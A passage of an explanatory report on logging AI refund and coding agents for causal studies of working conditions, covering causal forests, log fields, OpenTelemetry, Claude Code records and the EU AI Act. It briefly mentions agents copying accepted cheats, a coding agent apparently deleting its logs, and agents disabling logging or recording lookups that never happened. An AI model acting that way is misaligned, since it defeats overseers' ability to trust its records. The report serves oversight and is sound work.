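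Some estimates can be unreliable even when the sample is large. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2025), in *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects*, proved that common ways of growing a tree can produce tiny leaves, often near the edge of the data, even when the true effect is the same everywhere. The largest errors can then shrink extremely slowly as the sample grows, although the average error is small. Honesty (using separate data to choose the splits and to estimate the effects) doesn't solve this. Their proofs cover single trees, but guarantees for forests often assume that every split leaves a reasonable share of the data on both sides, which ordinary tree-growing rules don't ensure. The retailer therefore has more reason to distrust an estimate for its very largest refunds than one for a broad group.

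Honesty also leaves each tree with less data for finding good splits. Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, compared forests with and without honesty on 7,004 partly simulated datasets. To reach the same accuracy, honest forests needed up to 27% more data when effects varied strongly, but about 7% less when the variation was hardest to detect. Hou and Fernández-Loría recommend testing both kinds rather than using honesty by default to predict individual effects, though they accept that honesty has stronger theoretical support for confidence intervals. They also suggest that a signal weak enough to favor honesty may be too weak for any causal forest.

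### When a simpler model is enough

If the retailer already suspects that card type and language matter, it can use the same residuals in an ordinary regression:

Y − m̂(X) = (T − ê(X)) × (a + b × C + c × L + d × C × L) + error,

where C is 1 for a new card and L is 1 for a language other than English. In the example, a is 0.5 points, b and c are 0, and d is 5. This model has four numbers to estimate, and each has a clear meaning.

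The model works only if the analyst includes the right terms. Without the last one, even unlimited data would give the wrong effects:

| Requests | True effect | Model without C × L |
|---|---|---|
| New card, not in English | 5.5 points | 4.0 points |
| New card, in English | 0.5 points | 2.0 points |
| Other refund, not in English | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Other refund, in English | 0.5 points | −0.5 points |

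A forest can find the combination without an analyst specifying it in advance. *B-SLIM* (Balci, van de Wiel and Hoogland, 2026) is one compromise between the two approaches. It uses flexible trees to predict the outcome without treatment, but a regression with all pairs of features to estimate the effect. It pulls most of the regression coefficients toward zero to limit false discoveries. In simulations, it did better than a fully tree-based method when single features and pairs were enough to describe the effect, and worse when the effect was strongly non-linear.

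The same trade-off appears when an operator studies two conditions at once, such as a backlog and repeated rejection. *Factorial Multivariate Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) reports a simulation in which a linear model's error for the combined effect of two treatments was 0.67, compared with 0.37 for a causal forest that handled both together. Separate forests for each treatment could not estimate the combined effect.

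For a few groups named in advance, the analyst can average the doubly robust scores within each group. Netflix does this routinely, according to Chou and colleagues. In one analysis, the treatment had a positive average effect on whether members kept subscribing, but the effect differed widely between four segments, and one gained almost nothing from higher doses. Comparing groups directly can also detect variation that a forest misses. Athey and Wager's forest found no clear variation in the school data, but a direct comparison on students' existing mindset, one of two features named beforehand, found some. The program's effect differed by about 0.12 between schools with high and low mindset scores, roughly half the size of the average effect.

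Some companies avoid observational data for this purpose. *Closing the Loop* (Wong and Creux, 2026) describes a framework from Airbnb that estimates effects by segment but accepts only randomized experiments. Wong and Creux warn that an analysis involves many choices of model and metric, any of which can change the conclusion.

The choice of model can change the estimated effect. In a hospital study, *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026), a causal forest estimated an average effect of −0.067 (standard error 0.035), while a linear model estimated +0.068 (standard error 0.051). Neither estimate is clearly different from zero, and according to the study, the average matters little because effects vary so much between patients. But when two models give average effects with opposite signs, an operator should find out why before acting on either model's ranking of who is most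 affected.

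## What would an operator have to record?

For each task, an operator would have to record the conditions the agent faced, the rule that assigned them, what the agent had already read and what it then did. The operator has to record the conditions before the agent acts, because the agent's work can change them. Existing logging tools cover models, tool calls and token counts well. An operator usually has to add the state of the queue and the reason for each assignment, and logs could satisfy the EU's AI Act without either.

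### The fields that each method needs

All the examples in this table describe one invented refund request. The retailer's dispatcher gives the fast queue's instructions to requests that score 80 or more. It also sends requests to the overflow pool at random, 10% of them when the queue is quiet and 50% when more than 200 requests are waiting.

| Field | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
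| Model version and time of change | 4.1, since November 12, 09:00 | An update in the same week as a flood of work looks like an effect of the flood |
| Harness version and time of change | 2.16, since November 30, 06:15 | A new prompt or tool looks like condition-driven drift |
| Reasoning effort | Medium | The analyst can't separate the agent's response to a backlog from a setting that the harness lowered |
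| Server pool | Overflow | The analyst can't use the pool as an instrument |
| Queue state at assignment | 412 waiting, 480 agents working | The analyst can't estimate the effect of a backlog at all |
| Routing rule | Rule 12 | The analyst can't tell whether chance, a score or a person chose the pool |
| Score and cutoff | 80.4, cutoff 80 | Regression discontinuity is impossible |
| Probability of the assignment made | 0.5 | Weighting is wrong if the odds change during the day |
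| Task features fixed before work began | Refund, new card, Spanish, $84 | A harder mix of requests looks like worse behavior |
| Rejections so far | 3 | The analyst can't estimate the effect of rejection |
| Idle time | 8 seconds | A fault that begins after an hour of idleness looks random |
| Context length | 61,200 tokens | The effect of rejections mixes with the effect of a long context |
| Compaction events | One, at 13:20 | A rule lost in a summary looks like carelessness |
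| Notes read and written | Read N-207, wrote N-344 | The analyst can't trace behavior that spreads between agents |
| Parent and child agents | Child A-112 | A check by the child agent looks like a skipped check |
| Monitor version | 9 | A change in the monitor looks like a change in behavior |

Operators might easily forget to record the probability that each request had of being assigned to its pool. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive in quiet hours and 1,000 in busy ones. The overflow pool gets 100 of the quiet requests and 500 of the busy ones, so 83% of its work comes from busy hours, compared with 36% for the main pool. Although the dispatcher chose at random, a simple comparison of the pools would mix the effect of the pool with the effect of the hour. An analyst who has the recorded probabilities can correct for this by weighting the requests.

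If a language model writes the supervisor's messages, the operator should also save an unsent draft and its relative likelihood, as Athey and colleagues propose.

### One complete entry

The full record of the same request could look like this:

```
AT ASSIGNMENT      2026-12-01 14:03:10 UTC
Request            R-48213
Session, agent     S-9071, A-058
Customer           C-7F31 (pseudonym)
Task               refund, new card, Spanish, $84
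First message      M-48213 (in separate storage)
Model              4.1, since 2026-11-12 09:00 UTC
Harness            2.16, since 2026-11-30 06:15 UTC
Reasoning effort   medium
Queue              412 waiting, 480 agents working
Priority           rule 7: score 80.4, cutoff 80, fast queue
Pool               rule 12: overflow, probability 0.5
History            36 requests, 3 rejections this session
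Idle time          8 seconds
Context            61,200 tokens, last compaction 13:20:44
Notes read         N-207 (by A-031, 2026-11-28)
Parent agent       none
Keep full text     yes, probability 0.02

DURING THE WORK
14:03:24           A-058 started child agent A-112
14:03:31           A-112 looked up the customer: match
14:04:02           A-058 issued refund F-5520
14:04:09           A-058 wrote note N-344

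AT THE END         14:04:15
Ending             completed
Compactions        none during this request
Supervisor         accepted
Monitor            version 9: identity check completed
```

In this case the child agent looked up the customer, so the record of A-058 alone would look like a violation.

### Why the conditions come first

Suppose the queue grows by 10 requests a minute all morning. An agent takes three minutes on a request if it checks the customer's identity and one minute if it doesn't. If the harness recorded the queue length when the agent finished, the recorded queue would be 20 requests longer, on average, when the agent had done the check. A long queue would seem to make agents more careful even if it had no effect.

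Task features should also be recorded in a way that the agent's behavior can't affect. For example, the language label should come from the customer's first message, since a label based on the whole conversation could depend on how the agent replied. If a supervisor later rejects the work, the harness should record the rejection as a new entry with its own timestamp and leave the original values unchanged.

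To save space, logging software often decides at the start of an operation whether to keep a record of it. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, sets common formats for such records. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends supplying a few details when the operation starts, including the model's name and the server's address, because they can affect whether the record is kept. Queue length isn't among them, so an operator that wants to keep a larger share of records from busy hours would also have to supply it at the start.

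### Failed and abandoned sessions

Sessions that crash, time out or end early may be more common when the queue is long. If the operator deletes them, the remaining busy sessions will look better than they should.

Published results on coding sessions suggest how much this could matter. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked at Claude Code sessions that ran into trouble, such as failed tests. When the user appeared to be a novice, 60% of these sessions ended in at least partial success, compared with 80% to 81% for users rated intermediate or higher. Users abandoned 19% of the novice sessions and 5% to 7% of the others, where "abandoned" means that the session failed and produced no code. Excluding the abandoned sessions would raise the success rates to roughly 74% and 86%, shrinking the gap from about 20 points to about 12.

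Some logs leave out failures by design. Claude Code can optionally record what each tool returned, but according to Anthropic's documentation, it writes this record only when the call succeeds. A separate record shows that a call failed. An analyst who read only the returned text would miss an identity lookup that crashed.

A gap in the records may also mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting, as an OpenTelemetry (2026) blog post points out about empty dashboards. If the operator writes the first part of each entry before the agent starts, a session that crashes still leaves an incomplete entry. The operator can also compare the number of entries with the dispatcher's count of assignments to check for missing entries.

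### A random sample in full

The short entry is about a kilobyte, so the retailer can keep one for every request. The full text of a session, with everything the agent read and wrote, is much larger and more sensitive, but the retailer needs it to answer some questions. If the retailer learns in June that agents have been misleading customers about delivery dates, it can't tell from the short entries from spring how often this happened.

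The retailer could keep a full record of 2% of its 3,000 daily sessions, chosen at random when each session starts, or about 21,900 sessions a year. If agents misled customers in 2% of sessions, around 440 of the saved sessions would contain an example. People could use the same sample to measure the monitor's error rates, and the operator could run an old and a new monitor on identical sessions before switching.

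Keeping only the sessions that a monitor flagged would cost less but bring back the selection problem described earlier, in which flagged sessions made busy agents look more careful. The retailer can keep every flagged session as well as the random 2%, as long as it records why it kept each one. An analyst would give each flagged session a weight of 1 and each unflagged session a weight of 50.

The operator should sample whole sessions, because a single request without its history doesn't show what happened to the agent earlier. To rerun a session, the operator also needs the notes the agent read, the tool results, and the state of any random process in the environment, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp's saved files lacked.

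### What the OpenTelemetry conventions cover

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI standardize the names of log fields so that different tools can read the same records. The conventions are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post for the software company TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. They still had the status "Development", and the new repository had no official release as of August 21. Wang warns that two teams can both produce valid OpenTelemetry records and still disagree about what a model call means.

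The list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, which dates from the move, covers much of what an agent does. It has fields for the conversation, the agent and its version, the tools it called, their arguments and results, and the number of tokens the model read and wrote. It also has separate fields for the model the software requested and the model that answered, which is useful if a general name such as "latest" starts to point to a new version. Other fields cover memory. Latitude, which sells monitoring tools, documents one that holds the identifier and content of each memory record, so an operator can log which notes an agent read.

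Most of what a quasi-experiment needs was missing from that list. It had no field for:

- the length of the queue or the number of agents at work
- the routing rule, its score and cutoff, or the probability of an assignment
- the provider's server pool
- the reasoning effort setting
- compaction

The only item on the list about reasoning is the number of tokens the model used. That number can't replace a record of the reasoning setting, because it also depends on the task and on how the agent approached it.

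Operators can add their own fields, but another company's tools won't recognize the names of those fields. An operator that controls its dispatcher already has most of the missing values.

### What coding agents keep

Claude Code stores a file for each session on the user's computer and can send records to a company's server in OpenTelemetry's format. These records fill some of the gaps. freeCodeCamp describes using them to see usage by effort level and when compaction happened. A trace is a linked record of everything one prompt set off, and in it a subagent's model and tool calls appear under those of the agent that started it.

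However, according to Anthropic's documentation, an operator would have to turn on several settings first. Traces are off by default, and even when on, they omit prompt text and tool call details unless the operator chooses to include them. Usage metrics also omit the software version by default, which would make it hard to tell the effects of a new release from those of a new working condition.

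Another default could bias a study of long histories. Claude Code can log every request to the model, including the conversation so far, but by default it cuts each one off at 60 kilobytes. That is around 15,000 tokens of English, so only long conversations would be incomplete in the log. The operator can avoid this by having the software save the full text in separate files.

Claude Code has no data on how many refund requests are waiting, so the retailer's own software has to record that. Anthropic provides two ways to link this information to Claude Code's records. An operator can attach custom labels to a session, such as the name of its pool, but these are set before the session starts, so they would suit a changing queue poorly. When another program starts the session, it can pass an identifier to Claude Code, which then files its records under that program's trace. The dispatcher could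 record the queue length and the routing probability in that trace.

Anthropic also has an agent for general office work, Cowork. According to Anthropic, only companies with an Enterprise plan can retrieve transcripts of Cowork sessions on request.

### What a model's customers can't see

Most companies rent their models from a provider, which holds part of the record. A customer can save its own prompts, settings and results, but it usually can't see which server answered a request, how many other requests shared the batch, or whether the provider had changed something. For example, Anthropic's customers learned about the August 2025 routing fault from the company's later account.

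Reasoning is also partly hidden, so Vanik and Laurenzo asked Anthropic in their report to include at least the number of reasoning tokens in its responses. That number would have shown directly whether the model was reasoning less, but not why.

Customers can collect indirect evidence of server load. OpenTelemetry has a field for the time until the first piece of a response arrives, which tends to grow when servers are busy. This time also grows when the prompt is longer or the cache has expired, so an analyst should compare similar requests or send an identical test request every hour. If Claude Code connects directly to Anthropic's API, its traces can also include an identifier that links a request to the server's own trace. The identifier doesn't show the server's load, but it could help Anthropic find that trace if a customer reports a problem.

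### Storage, privacy and access

The storage an operator needs for full text depends heavily on how it saves that text. Suppose a session has 100 steps and its context grows steadily to 60,000 tokens. Saving everything the model read at each step would take about 12 megabytes, because most of the text repeats. Saving each new piece once would take about 0.24 megabytes. At 3,000 sessions a day, the first method would take about 36 gigabytes a day and the second about 0.7 gigabytes.

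Privacy is the harder problem because refund requests contain names, addresses and sometimes complaints about private matters. By default, OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out instructions, inputs and outputs, citing storage costs, regulation and the need for different access rules for operational and user data. For live systems with sensitive data, they recommend storing the text elsewhere and putting only a reference in the log. The sample entry stores the customer's first message this way.

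An analyst can then estimate the effect of a backlog without reading any messages. The customer's pseudonym should stay the same across requests so the analyst can group each person's sessions. Even with a pseudonym, a rare combination such as a Finnish customer, a new card and an exact amount could identify someone. The retailer can round the amount, but rounding the priority score would ruin a comparison of requests just above and below the cutoff.

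Customers may also have a right to have their data deleted. If people who had a bad experience ask for this more often, the remaining records will make the agents look better than they were. The retailer should at least count the deletions in busy and quiet periods separately, if the law allows it.

The agents should not have access to these records, because a log of past sessions could contain cheats that were accepted, like those that agents copied in Vaid's experiments.

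### Logs that agents can change

A coding agent can usually edit files on the computer where it works, possibly including its own session logs. Most of the January records for the Claude Code audit were missing because, as Vanik put it, "claude deleted my January logs". It isn't clear whether the agent ran a delete command or the software removed old files automatically.

An agent could also switch off logging without changing old records. Anthropic notes that settings in a project's files can turn off some of Claude Code's records unless an administrator has locked them. Coding agents routinely edit project files, so an operator should lock these settings.

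It is safer to send each entry immediately to a server where the agent can't edit or delete anything. The operator can also make later changes visible by storing a short code with each entry, calculated from the entry and the code before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁),

where H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that is practically impossible to forge. Changing an old entry would change its code and every code after it. If the operator keeps a copy of the latest code somewhere else, it can detect the change.

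This protects only what reached the log. An agent that writes its own entries could still record a lookup that never happened, so the dispatcher should record the assignment, and the lookup and refund tools should record their own use.

### How Anthropic studied 400,000 sessions

A company can also have a model read the transcripts and give researchers only its labels. Anthropic's study of expertise used this method on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model sorted each session into one of nine kinds of work, estimated what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace, rated the user's expertise and judged whether the session succeeded. The researchers then checked some labels against automatic records, which showed changes to code in more than 90% of the sessions labeled as creating or modifying code.

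Labels like these can help analysts adjust for confounding. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in those seven months, so an analyst comparing October with April would need to account for that change.

But a label for a whole session loses the order of events. Anthropic found that 15% of sessions with users rated as novices reached verified success, which requires evidence such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions with users rated intermediate or higher. The comparison adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software. However, the model rated expertise from the same transcript, partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way around, so a session that went badly for some other reason could have made its user look less expert. Anthropic acknowledges that its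 adjustments only partly address the concern that something other than expertise explains the difference.

The accuracy of the labels is also uncertain. Anthropic notes that Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as a reliable standard. The labels' agreement with automatic records is reassuring, but researchers studying working conditions would also need to know whether the model mislabels long or troubled sessions more often.

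The study left out sessions that run without a person, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Those sessions are probably the most similar to a fleet of refund agents.

An operator could adapt the method to study causal effects. One model could label the task from the customer's first message alone, and another could label the agent's behavior without access to the queue length. The operator would add the conditions from the dispatcher's records, run the analysis on individual sessions in a secure system, and release only the estimates. The operator would still need the random sample of full text to answer questions nobody thought to ask in advance.

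### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for logs from "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. An ordinary refund agent would probably not count as one. Three articles matter most:

- **Article 12** requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.
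- **Article 19** requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
- **Article 26** sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the systems, again for logs under their control.

Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the six-month period. These duties don't apply yet because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Those rules will apply from December 2, 2027, to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as toys.

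A company could probably comply without recording enough to study working conditions. Article 12 describes what logs are for but lists their contents only for remote biometric identification. None of the three articles mentions queue length, routing probabilities or the notes an agent has read. A hiring company's logs could include every decision its agent made but not whether 10 or 1,000 applications were waiting at the time.

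Six months may also be too short, because at 3,000 sessions a day, detecting a doubling of a very rare violation could take most of a year, as calculated earlier. The deployer and the provider may each hold only part of the record, and these articles don't require them to combine their logs for a study.
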